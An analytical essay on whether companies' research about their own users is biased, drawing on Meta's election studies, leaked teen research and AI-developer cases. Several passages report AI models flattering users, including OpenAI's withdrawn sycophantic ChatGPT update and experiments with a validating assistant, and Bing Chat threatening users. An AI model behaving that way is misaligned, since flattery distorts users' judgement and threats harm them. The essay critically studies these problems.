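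Users rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher than chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The tweets it selected also expressed more anger and more hostility towards the other political side. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. So time spent suggested that users clearly preferred the ranking, while their ratings suggested a very weak preference for it overall and the opposite preference for political tweets.

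Participants had to use Twitter at least a few times a week, so the sample excluded anyone the ranking had already driven away. This could have made satisfaction with the ranking look higher than it would have with former users included.

Relying on what people say they want also has drawbacks. In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by their stated preferences and kept the top ten. The resulting tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement ranking. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Because the pool was so small, it contained few civil tweets from opponents, so a larger one might have given a better result.

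AI assistants raise a similar problem with ratings. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them excessively, in three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI model for eight turns. Some got a version that took their side. Its instructions, given in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, were to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", while the other version's were to treat them as the opposite.

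On a seven-point scale, participants whose side the model took were about one point more convinced that they were in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Across the three experiments, participants rated the flattering answers roughly 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the two experiments with a reported percentage, participants were also 13 per cent more inclined to use the model again. A developer that trained its assistant on such ratings would make it more flattering, and could truthfully say that users preferred it that way.

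The size of the preference for flattery is hard to judge because the experiments had no neutral version. One version of the model approved of everything and the other disapproved of everything. Participants in the live chats may have had good reason to dislike being told they were wrong about a conflict in which nobody had established who was at fault. The researchers acknowledge the missing baseline and explain that people often took "neutral" answers as approval. They also measured whether people intended to return, not whether they did. Still, the researchers assigned the versions at random, so the flattering version did change how people saw their own conduct.

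### Which way the company's interest points

The sponsor of a drug trial nearly always wants the same thing, which is for its drug to do well. A company that studies its users can have several interests at once, and it can present decisions that serve any of them as what users want:

| What the company gains | What its assistant does | How the company can explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer use | Ends every answer with a question | People enjoy exploring a topic |
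| Lower computing cost | Returns one page on a forty-page lease | People don't read long answers |
| Less legal exposure | Won't say whether two medicines are safe together | People would rather hear it from a pharmacist |
| Better publicity | Refuses to write a cruel joke about a colleague | People regret sending such things |

The assistant indulges users in the first case and overrules them in the other three. All four explanations could be true, so critics need to look for refusals that save a company money or trouble as well as for flattery and addictive features.

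A company's own interests can also conflict. Mint's *Hey ChatGPT, is this goodbye?* reports that OpenAI began testing adverts in the free and low-cost versions of ChatGPT in some markets. Suppose each message costs a developer half a cent in computing, and adverts bring in one cent per message from free users, while subscribers see no adverts and pay a flat monthly fee. An additional message then earns the developer half a cent if it comes from a free user and loses it half a cent if it comes from a subscriber. The developer would gain from finding that free users like long conversations and subscribers like short ones.

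This flexibility is also a problem for critics, because someone can think of an interest served by whatever a company concludes about its users. The fact that a company benefits from its conclusion is therefore weak evidence of bias unless the critic can say in advance which conclusion would earn the company more from that product. In the example, the critic could predict opposite biases for free users and subscribers, and would have to withdraw the accusation if the developer's findings about the two groups were the same.

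### A feature that raises messages

Suppose a company runs an A/B test to see what happens when its assistant ends each answer with a question, such as "Would you like to see a comparison?" Users who get these questions send 8 per cent more messages. The company wants to know whether users want the feature.

Messages would probably rise either way. People who like the questions will answer them, but people who don't may still answer out of politeness or passing curiosity. A writer for TechRadar's *ChatGPT vous bombarde de questions après chaque réponse ?* describes how easily half an hour could go on reading about celebrities with heart valve surgery after ChatGPT offered to list them. Say that a rise of this size has a probability of 0.9 if users want the feature and 0.8 if they don't. By Bayes's rule, someone who began at 50 per cent should move to

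(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

So the company has learned almost nothing from the experiment about what users want. Running it on ten million people instead of ten thousand wouldn't help much, because a larger test would make the company more certain that messages rose by 8 per cent but wouldn't show why.

Now the company adds a switch for turning the questions off, and 40 per cent of users do so. Say that this has a probability of 0.1 if users want the feature and 0.6 if they don't. The new probability is

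(0.53 × 0.1) / (0.53 × 0.1 + 0.47 × 0.6) ≈ 0.16

The second measure changes the estimate from slightly favourable to strongly unfavourable. A company that stopped after the first could sincerely report that users supported the feature. Without the switch, it would have no second figure to hide. A team whose target is more messages has little reason to build the switch.

The calculation simplifies by treating users as all wanting the feature or all not wanting it, when some of the 60 per cent who kept it may love it. It also assumes that, once we know whether users want the feature, the rise in messages doesn't further help predict how many will switch it off. And that number depends on how many users can find the switch. TechRadar's writer found one in ChatGPT's mobile app but none on the website, where users had to type an instruction instead. A company could cut the share who switch the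 feature off from 40 per cent to 4, without making users any happier, by hiding the switch well enough.

Research on real conversations doesn't settle how people feel about the questions AI models ask them. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) reports that curious questions from AI models are associated with richer user engagement, but users who were already interested may have both prompted more of these questions and written fuller replies. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), an interview study about using AI models for mental health support, one participant saw the questions at the end of every chat as a device borrowed from social media to keep people engaged.

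Users also change their behavior as they get used to an assistant. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) cites evidence that people adjust their prompts to get better answers and use a model less after seeing it make mistakes. If people learn to reply "no, just finish the table", the message count will rise because they are working around the feature.

Having more measures doesn't help if the company can choose among them after seeing the results, as a team chasing a quarterly target might. Even if the questions have no effect, testing five independent measures at the usual 5 per cent level gives a 23 per cent chance of at least one false positive. Only about half of these false positives would be increases, but the company may be able to use the decreases too, because it can present a rise in messages as interest and a fall as quicker answers.

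### When a company overrules what users say

Finally, the developer must decide whether the inferred preference should override the user's request. To send one page to the tenant who asked for a comment on every clause, the developer has to treat that request as a kind of mistake.

Behaviour alone can't show that it was one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They represent what a person wants as a reward function *R*, and the way the person turns wants into actions, mistakes included, as a planner *p*. What we observe is the person's behaviour, π, so that

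*p*(*R*) = π

For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that connects them. If the tenant stops reading after a page, he may have wanted only a page and acted sensibly, or he may have wanted to read every clause and have a planner that gives up when he is tired. In the extreme case, if he wanted the opposite of everything he seems to want and were perfectly incompetent at getting it, he would behave in exactly the same way.

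Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such explanations can't be dismissed as too complicated, because the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, and some absurd explanations are simpler still. One of these is that the person has no preferences and just happens to act this way. Observing the person in more situations doesn't help either. Choosing among the explanations requires assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and those can't come from the observations alone.

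Armstrong and Mindermann point out, though, that in practice people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions. Nobody would suggest that the tenant wants to lose his deposit. But we can't tell from those shared assumptions whether he stopped reading because he had what he needed or because he was tired. The developer has to decide that, and one answer costs it less money than the other.

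Claims about considered preferences, meaning what people would want on reflection, leave the most room for judgement. If a company claims that people sent more messages, the claim can be checked against its logs. If it claims that people say they want short answers, someone else can run a survey with different wording. But a claim about considered preferences depends on how much people reflect, what information they have and which of their impulses count as mistakes. The company can also explain away contrary evidence by saying that users who complain haven't thought it through and that those who stop complaining have come to agree. Kunda argued that motivated reasoning is limited by the need for a reasonable justification, but that limit hardly applies here because a justification is nearly always available.

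We should be suspicious of a company that relies selectively on what users say and what they do. It might cite what users ask for to defend a flattering assistant, and what they actually read to defend a short review of a lease. Either argument may be right, since people sometimes know what they want and sometimes don't. But if the company's choice of evidence keeps matching its interests across many decisions, users' psychology is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

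Some claims about considered preferences can be tested, at least roughly. Cheng and colleagues suggest in their preprint that people may stop preferring flattery once they recognize it. An experimenter could check this by telling people which response is flattering and asking again which they prefer. The developer in the lease example could wait until some tenants have moved out, show them both versions of the review and what each clause had cost them, and ask which version they wish they had read. Their answers would depend partly on how the developer presented the costs, but they could count against the one-page version, which the developer's current evidence is unlikely to do.

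## What is known about companies that study their own users

Most public evidence about companies that study their own users is about social media companies, and much of it concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta's researchers have worked with outside academics and published papers of their own. Leaked documents show that the company also kept some of its researchers' results to itself.

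### Ties between researchers and platforms

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) looked for company ties in 295 articles about social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. It counted an article as tied if, in the last three to five years, at least one author had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, taken research money from one of them, or collaborated with their employees. The exact period depended on the journal's disclosure rules.

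By this definition, 49 per cent of the articles had a tie that the authors should have disclosed. Only 20 per cent of the articles revealed a tie anywhere. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had such a tie.

The true figure could be higher, because the researchers relied on public records. When they checked journal editors' CVs, the public records showed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. But their definition of a tie is broad. The most common tie was past collaboration, and a single co-author who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee may be enough to count. The figure for financial ties alone would probably be lower.

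The ties were concentrated in a small group. Only 21 per cent of the 1,210 authors had one, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79 per cent of the years of company funding and collaboration. Almost all authors with six or more of these articles had ties. Academic editors with ties handled about a third of the articles that had an academic editor. The researchers estimate that about 80 per cent of the articles had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie, though this assumes that the 82 reviewers who let journals print their names are typical of the rest.

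Tied articles also differed in subject. The researchers sorted the articles into five groups by the earlier work they cited. Ties were unusually common in the group about why people share misinformation, and unusually rare in the group about platform dynamics, such as how a network's structure spreads content. One would expect this pattern if companies preferred research that blames users. Access to company data doesn't obviously explain it, since many of the misinformation studies were experiments on sharing false headlines, which researchers can run without a platform's help.

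However, the study measures the articles' ties and topics but not their conclusions, which Teimouri and colleagues did classify for meat. It therefore can't show whether tied studies favour the companies more often than independent ones do. The researchers also say they can't tell whether ties change what scientists work on or whether companies choose scientists who already work on convenient topics. They haven't released the dataset, which would identify individuals, so others would struggle to check the count. The researchers also have some ties of their own. West, for instance, was named on a 2018 Meta grant, though he received no money from it.

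### The terms of the 2020 election study

The most ambitious attempt to combine a company's data with outside judgement began in spring 2020, when Meta agreed to let academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the US presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team. The founders of Social Science One, which arranges partnerships between companies and academics, had recommended them to Meta, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*. Stroud and Tucker chose 15 more academics, all with existing connections to Social Science One.

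Meta paid for the research, but the academics took none of the money. Many had other financial ties to the company. In disclosures filed with the National Bureau of Economic Research, Gentzkow, Freelon and colleagues report that seven of them, including Stroud and Tucker, had received research funding directly from Meta.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, promised that the company had no authority to restrict the findings, whether or not they were favourable. He also pointed out in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (Clegg, 2023) that the researchers had registered their plans and hypotheses in advance. Princeton SPIA (2023) reports that the academics had the final say on the text and that Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons.

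These terms were unusually good, and the project was observed unusually closely. Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, served as its rapporteur, sitting through more than 500 hours of meetings and interviewing 41 of the people involved. Interviewed in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), he said the work was rigorous and trustworthy but shouldn't be a model for others, describing it as "independence by permission".

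Some of what Wagner saw explains the phrase. Meta let the academics switch existing features off or change the order of posts, but it wouldn't let them invent new features that might reduce polarisation. The academics couldn't hold the raw data on individual users, so Meta's staff ran the analyses and sometimes shared their screens. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. Meta refused one team's request for data on who follows whom. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

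The order of the papers raised a similar question. Meta's researchers thought the experiments that changed people's feeds were the least likely to show large effects, and recommended finishing them first. These experiments were also the quickest to analyse and the easiest to publish in a leading journal, so the academics had good reasons to agree. But as a result, most of the first headlines were about Facebook having little effect.

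### What the experiments found

The first four papers appeared in July 2023, and another followed in July 2026. Four of the experiments went as follows:

| Change to the feed | Effect on what people saw | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, instead of Facebook's ranking | More content from untrustworthy sources | None detected |
| No reshared posts | Less political news | None detected, but people knew less about the news |
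| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | Less content that matched their own politics | Close to zero |
| No posts from sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught | About 70 per cent less content from these sources | None detected |

These results are informative. For example, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that seven of the eight main estimates in the third experiment were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The estimates are precise enough to rule out all but small effects of that change over that period.

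But the changes were small compared with everything else that shapes people's politics. For three months in the fourth experiment, the researchers removed about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu calls the study good science but worries about what companies will say it proves. Untrustworthy sources supplied only 1.1 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw, but for the most exposed 2.5 per cent of users, they supplied about 60 per cent of the political and social content from pages and groups. A source counted as untrustworthy only once Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it twice, so the finding that exposure is rare applies only to the sources they detected.

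Like the meat industry, Meta could benefit from a finding of no difference, because it would help clear its features of blame. Short experiments with modest changes make that finding more likely, even if everyone involved is honest. Features that really had little effect would produce the same finding.

Meta's public statements went further than the papers. Clegg wrote that the papers added to evidence that key features of Meta's platforms don't "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought some of the statement's claims went beyond these papers and the wider literature. CJR reports that some of the project's researchers and officials at *Science* also objected to Meta's account. *Science* had headlined its coverage "Wired to Split", and Meta reportedly asked it to add a question mark.

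Not every result suited the company. One of the papers found considerable ideological segregation in the political news people saw, and attributed part of it to Facebook's algorithms. Solomon Messing, who had co-written an earlier Facebook study of polarisation, made the strongest objection to that claim. His *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* argues that the effect of ranking disappears when one looks at individual links instead of whole websites. If Messing is right, the project made Facebook's algorithm look worse than it was, which would be unlikely if Meta had controlled the conclusions.

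### The temporary measures

The most serious dispute concerns the first experiment in the table. It ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9 per cent smaller share of Facebook's ranked feed than of the chronological one. This suggested that Facebook's algorithm protected people from misinformation. But around the election in early November, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures intended to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy content. The control group was therefore using a version of Facebook with less of this content than usual.

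Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, estimated the effect from a different set of Meta data. They found that untrustworthy news fell by around 24 per cent as a share of news views on Facebook in the months after election day. They concluded that the measures might account for a considerable part of the reduction that the experimenters had attributed to the ranked feed.

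A rough calculation shows how large that part might be. If the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed is set at 100, the ranked feed averaged 59. If the measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24 per cent from 3 November onwards, it would have averaged about 68 without them. The ordinary algorithm would then have reduced untrustworthy content by 32 per cent instead of 41, which shrinks the original finding by less than a quarter. This assumes that the measures caused the whole fall, that they did not affect the chronological feed and that people read the same amount each day.

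The figures could be too high or too low. Bagchi and colleagues did not use the same ratings of news sources as the original study. They also note that election falsehoods may have surged after the vote, in which case the measures' effect was larger than 24 per cent. The calculation can't show whether people's attitudes would have changed if the comparison had been with Facebook's normal feed.

The original authors replied that a different algorithm might have changed their results, but they stood by them. *Is big tech harming society?* (Graham, 2024) reports this reply and also Meta's statement that it had told the researchers about the changes at the time. In their 2025 article on industry influence, Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the measures secret and compare them to fitting air filters in a factory only while someone measures its pollution. "Secret" seems too strong, because Platformer's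 article about the first papers, *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*, already mentioned that the measures had been in force. But the public still doesn't know when most of them began or what each one did.

The argument continued in *PNAS*. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two of the project's academics, agreed that companies have too much power over data but denied letting Meta control how they coded their variables. In *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, the critics answered that the project relied on Meta's own classifiers, which outsiders can't replicate, and that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the temporary measures.

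The critics are right to complain about the last point. Even if Meta did tell the academics and nobody meant to mislead, a reader of the paper would still have taken the control group's feed for an ordinary one. Registering the study in advance didn't help, because the plan bound the researchers but didn't limit what Meta's engineers did to the product. The critics also had to use Meta's data, from a dataset the company hasn't updated since 2022.

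### Different thresholds for benefits and harms

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also argue that Meta's researchers have used a looser threshold for statistical significance when studying benefits than when studying harms. A 2010 study of Facebook and well-being counted results as significant if *p* was below 0.1, twice the usual limit of 0.05. Studies crediting Facebook with higher election turnout used the usual limit, and the 2020 project used a stricter one.

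The critics' example comes from an experiment in which the project paid people to stay off the platforms. Those who left Facebook voted for Donald Trump 2.6 per cent less, with a *p*-value of 0.015. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised the *p*-value to 0.076, and the researchers reported that the effect wasn't significant. The corrected result would still have counted as significant under the well-being study's threshold.

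The ordinary reason for such corrections is that an experiment with many outcomes is likely to produce some false positives by chance. The project's researchers controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those they announce. The standard method ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies each by the number of tests and divides by its rank. If the smallest of five *p*-values were 0.015, it would become 0.075, close to the figure in this case.

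The charge of a double standard is therefore weaker than it looks. The benefit studies that Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite had different authors from the 2020 project and mostly came out years earlier, when many social scientists were less strict about correcting for multiple tests. The outside academics chose the project's methods, and at least in the like-minded-sources study they registered the correction before they could know which results it would weaken. The charge would be stronger if the same team, in the same year, had corrected its findings of harm but not its findings of benefit.

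Still, a strict threshold helps a company that would like to hear that its product has no effect, because it misses more real effects as well as reducing false alarms. The result is suggestive evidence that Facebook changes votes. "Not significant after correction" doesn't mean that the effect is zero, though a press office can easily make it sound as if it does.

### What companies publish about their own remedies

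A company that wants to seem responsible has a reason to publish findings about remedies that worked and keep quiet about those that failed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of a 2023 paper by Facebook employees, who found that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several key accounts at once. Facebook was responding to a surge of hate speech during the protests of 2020. Surges tend to subside, so some of the fall would probably have happened without the bans.

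Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they know of no published Facebook study in which an intervention against hate speech failed, although the company must have tried several. They infer that it probably published the one that worked. This is a reasonable guess, but it can't be confirmed without the company's records. Oostrom had the same problem with unpublished drug trials, except that she could count them in a public registry.

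The choice of outcome can also make a remedy look better. Researchers at Twitter, now X, tested whether notes written by other users reduce the spread of misleading posts. They measured the fall in engagement after a note appeared, when most of the sharing had usually happened. Suppose people would share a false post 1,000 times without a note, but a note appears after 900 shares and halves the remaining 100. The company can truthfully report a 50 per cent reduction, although the note reduced total shares by only 5 per cent.

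### Meta's research on teenagers

The clearest evidence of companies withholding unwelcome findings comes from leaks. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal documents that included research on Instagram's harmful effects on teenagers' mental health. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also describe a later internal finding that "eating disorder adjacent content" made up 10.5 per cent of the feeds of teenagers with body image issues, compared with 3.3 per cent for other teenagers.

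A threefold difference should worry anyone responsible for the product, but it doesn't show that Instagram caused the teenagers' problems. Teenagers who already felt bad about their bodies may have looked at more of this content, and the algorithm may then have shown them more of it. An experiment could help separate these explanations, and Meta is in a much better position to run one than anyone else.

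In 2025 four current or former Meta employees gave Congress another set of documents. They alleged that the company had hidden research on risks to children who used its virtual reality headsets, that it had deleted or edited evidence of harm, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. That could well be true of some records, but it doesn't address the allegation about the lawyers. That allegation is more troubling because, if researchers never collected the data, no one could later leak it.

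Leaks are a poor guide to how often companies find harm, since employees are unlikely to risk their jobs over reassuring results. Some of the internal research that has come out is less damning. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* describes an internal Facebook study in which large changes to the algorithm had no measurable effect on well-being. Facebook's researchers doubted that general questions about people's feelings could detect such effects, and suggested asking about specific experiences instead.

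Four academic teams are to receive data about teenage users through a partnership between Meta and the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the teams are not allowed to request the specific content the teenagers saw. They could therefore find that time on Instagram has little relation to mood, but miss a serious effect of dieting posts on the teenagers who see the most of them.

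### AI developers

AI developers also draw conclusions from what their users do and how they rate answers, and OpenAI has described one case in which this went wrong. In April 2025 it updated the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had given new weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the launch, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but A/B tests suggested that users liked it, and the company relied on the tests.

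OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. Its account contains no evidence that money swayed anyone, and the company reversed the change quickly once people complained. But staff did favour a positive measurement over a negative judgement, even though the measurement didn't show whether users would want the flattery on reflection. The case fits the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people rated flattering answers higher.

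Data on users' preferences can also mislead when companies choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. It reports that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. A score chosen this way tends to be too high, even though every vote is genuine. The ranking's organisers disputed parts of the analysis. Some of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, so they also had a stake in it.

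Developers sometimes publish findings that reflect badly on their products. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for conversations in which the company's assistant, Claude, might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, but users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion. That is a problem for a company that uses ratings to judge its product. Its publication counts against the view that developers publish only what suits them, but it doesn't show what else they have found. Bak-Coleman and colleagues mention the researcher Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google after she refused to retract a paper on the problems of large language models.

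### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare company and independent findings about users on the same question and the same product, as Oostrom did for drugs. The ties study counts topics, and the disputes about Meta concern individual studies. This evidence shows how a company's interests could influence a result, but it doesn't establish that they do or how large the average effect would be.

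Experiments in which people stop using Facebook may offer the best chance of such a comparison, because anyone can pay people to deactivate their accounts. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports an experiment from the 2022 French presidential election. It also combines the result with those of earlier experiments and finds that deactivation raised well-being by 0.05 standard deviations on average. Researchers could compare the estimates from experiments the company took part in with those from experiments it did not. The answer would be very uncertain, because there are only a handful of these experiments and they took place in different countries and years.

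Feed experiments are harder to match than drug trials. Oostrom could rely on Prozac being the same drug whoever paid for the trial, but Facebook changed even between October and November 2020. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thinks a later feed experiment directly challenges the result that the academics got with Meta. However, two experiments can disagree because they changed different things or because the platform changed in between.

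## Where the comparison with sponsored research holds and where it fails

Without matched studies of the same product's users, the case for distrusting companies' claims about them rests on an analogy with sponsored research. It goes like this:

1. A financial stake shifts the results that researchers report, usually without fraud.
2. It does so through freedom of judgement, which researchers have in every field, including those far from medicine and nutrition.
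3. A company that studies its own users has a stake in the answer and at least as much freedom.
4. Outsiders have fewer ways to check its work than they have to check a drug trial.

If all of this is true, when a company makes a claim about its users that suits the company, readers should believe it less than they would the same claim from a source with no stake. They don't have to assume it is false.

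Roig-Loscertales would reject the argument from the start because he thinks nobody has shown that industry money introduces a systematic error. Oostrom's comparisons of the same drugs under different sponsors are good evidence against his view, even though unpublished trials may explain most of the gap she found. A company can withhold a disappointing user test, just as a drug maker can withhold a trial. For someone deciding how far to trust a company's claims, it matters little whether the published studies are distorted or the unwelcome ones are missing.

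### Evidence from schools and central banks

Developers who sell teaching programmes to schools often test those programmes themselves. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) used the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government database of education research, to compare evaluations that developers ran or commissioned with independent ones. The developers' evaluations found substantially larger effects on average. Wolf and colleagues also give evidence that the programmes in those evaluations weren't simply more effective, so the gap seems to come from how the programmes were tested or which tests were published.

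The education magazine Kappan summarises some explanations that Wolf has suggested. Developers may choose not to publish unfavourable results, exclude pupils who are unlikely to benefit, or write their own tests of success. A company that studies its users can do all three. For example, it can count only the people who kept a feature switched on and score the feature on a satisfaction index that its own staff devised.

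Central banks are a closer match, because their staff study the bank's own decisions. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared central bank researchers' and academics' papers on quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds to stimulate the economy. The central bank papers found larger effects on output and inflation, and used more positive language in their abstracts. Central bank researchers who reported larger effects on output later had better careers, and a survey found that the banks' management was heavily involved in producing research.

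Two other economists, Weale and Wieladek, showed that some of the results lose statistical significance when extreme estimates are given less weight. Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2023) replied that they see no reason to do this, since most of those estimates come from influential central bank papers in respected journals. That is a fair defence of the papers, but it also suggests that a few optimistic studies account for much of the gap. The link with careers is ambiguous too, because the researchers who found larger effects may just have been better economists. Still, central banks don't sell quantitative easing, so if the gap is real, it shows that having a reputation at stake can be enough to bias in-house research.

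Researchers also have a lot of freedom in their analysis, even when someone else picks the question and data. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models. Most of the results were close to zero, but they ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A company's analysts have more freedom than these teams did, because they can usually choose the question and data as well.

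### Whether a company can afford to misread its users

Drug companies run trials partly to persuade regulators and doctors. Much of a company's research on its users stays inside the company and is meant to help managers decide what to launch. If the analysts fool themselves, the company launches things people don't want and loses money. So one might expect internal research to be more honest than sponsored research.

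This is the best objection to the comparison, and it is right about some kinds of claim. A company that wrongly predicts how many people will cancel will soon find out. But it can predict cancellations perfectly and still be wrong about what people want. Suppose the developer of the lease assistant has 100,000 subscribers who pay $20 a month. Full reviews cost it $3 per subscriber each month and one-page summaries cost $1. It switches everyone to the summaries, and 3 per cent of them leave:

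| | Full reviews | One-page summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 100,000 | 97,000 |
| Monthly margin per subscriber | $17 | $19 |
| Total monthly margin | $1,700,000 | $1,843,000 |

The developer is $143,000 a month better off, and would still be ahead if 10 per cent of subscribers had left. Suppose that most of the remaining subscribers would prefer the full review, but not strongly enough to switch to another assistant. Then the developer is wrong that people prefer summaries, and it can't discover the mistake from its accounts. A rival that offers full reviews might eventually expose the mistake, but only if it can afford to provide them and users know it exists.

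Even when a company's internal research is accurate, its public statements may not be reliable, because managers can choose what to publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that technology companies are more likely than most to notice harm during ordinary work, because their products already collect data on users. They cite leaked documents showing that Meta's staff were worried as early as 2017 about children lying about their ages to use virtual reality products.

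### Products that shape what people want

A drug's effect on blood pressure doesn't depend on what its maker believes, so if the maker's trial exaggerates the effect, a later trial of the same drug can show this. But people's preferences about a product depend partly on the product, so a company's mistaken belief about what its users want can become true as they use the product.

Suppose that in January 60 per cent of an assistant's users prefer long answers. The company misreads its data, concludes that most prefer short ones, and makes all answers short. Some users get used to skimming, and others forget what the long answers contained. By December only 40 per cent prefer long answers. An independent researcher who surveys the users in December will confirm the company's conclusion, although it was wrong when the company acted on it.

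The comparison is weak in one respect, because a product can change what its users want. Researchers can't settle whether a company was biased in January by surveying its users in December, and the product will probably have changed in other ways too. Bias also becomes harder to define. If users come to prefer the short answers a company gives them, they may have discovered that short answers are better, in which case the change helped them, or they may have adapted to what they were given, as people do with a smaller flat.

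The difficulty doesn't help the company, though. It can truthfully say in December that most users prefer short answers, but not that it shortened the answers because users preferred them that way, since the preference came afterwards. The company could test for adaptation by giving a random group of users long answers for a few months and then letting them choose. If many kept the long answers, the December survey was measuring habit. The experiment would be easy to run, but the company would gain little commercially from it.

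### One company with the product, the data and the analysis

In medicine, when a company pays for a trial, the patients are usually treated by doctors at hospitals, which have their own records and ethics committees. The separation is far from complete, since drug companies often design trials and analyse the data. It may still matter, because Nejstgaard and colleagues found signs of exaggeration only in studies that looked at whether funders could influence the trial. If that thin evidence is right, user research is at greater risk of exaggeration, because the company does everything itself.

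The outside checks are also weaker. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that journals don't typically require technology researchers to register their experiments, as medical journals do for trials. Journals routinely waive ethics approval for companies' experiments, including some that tried to alter people's emotions or voting. Company employees usually sign non-disclosure agreements and need permission to publish.

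Outsiders who obtain data from a company often have nothing to check it against. Academics who joined Social Science One waited almost two years for one Facebook dataset. Several papers had used it before anyone discovered that it lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that this was deliberate, but an error of that size could hardly have lasted so long if a second organisation had held the records.

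AI developers can be similarly selective. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, an assistant Microsoft announced in February 2023. It sometimes became aggressive and even threatened users. Casper and colleagues say Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them.

Companies have an advantage over medical researchers because they can run a randomised test on millions of people and repeat it the next week if they doubt the result. This reduces errors due to chance, though it can't fix a bad measure. A lack of outside checks makes people less likely to catch bias that has other causes, but it doesn't create bias itself.

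### Judging a claim by its source

Some researchers think this way of arguing is unfair. Rothman's *Conflict of interest. The new McCarthyism in science* (1993) compares the concern about researchers' interests to the hunt for communists in 1950s America. Roig-Loscertales complains that critics treat private funding as an "original sin". The objection is that a claim is true or false whoever makes it, so rejecting it because of its source is a fallacy.

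When the whole argument is in front of us, we can judge it on its merits, whoever makes it. Casper and colleagues complain that an article on AI policy didn't disclose the company ties of five of its seventeen authors. The article argued that governments should demand strong evidence of risk before adopting far-reaching rules. Someone who disagrees needs to say what is wrong with that argument, and pointing to the authors' shareholdings doesn't do that. The ties should have been disclosed, but they matter mainly for what readers have to take on trust, such as whether the authors described the evidence fairly.

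Readers have to take a company's claims about its users almost entirely on trust. "Our tests show that people prefer shorter answers" is testimony that readers can't check, so it is reasonable to ask whether the company has a stake in the claim. If the company released its test plans, its data and the results of every similar test, readers could examine those, and the source of the claim would matter much less.

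People who make the fallacy charge also assume that mentioning a conflict of interest is an accusation. *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals* replies by citing a 1993 article in which Dennis Thompson made clear that conflict-of-interest rules don't assume that most researchers give in to financial temptation. A judge who owns shares in the defendant's company should step aside even if she would have ruled fairly, because nobody else can tell whether she would have. Likewise, we discount a company's claims because of what we know about its circumstances, and this will sometimes be unfair to an honest company.

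### How large the discount should be

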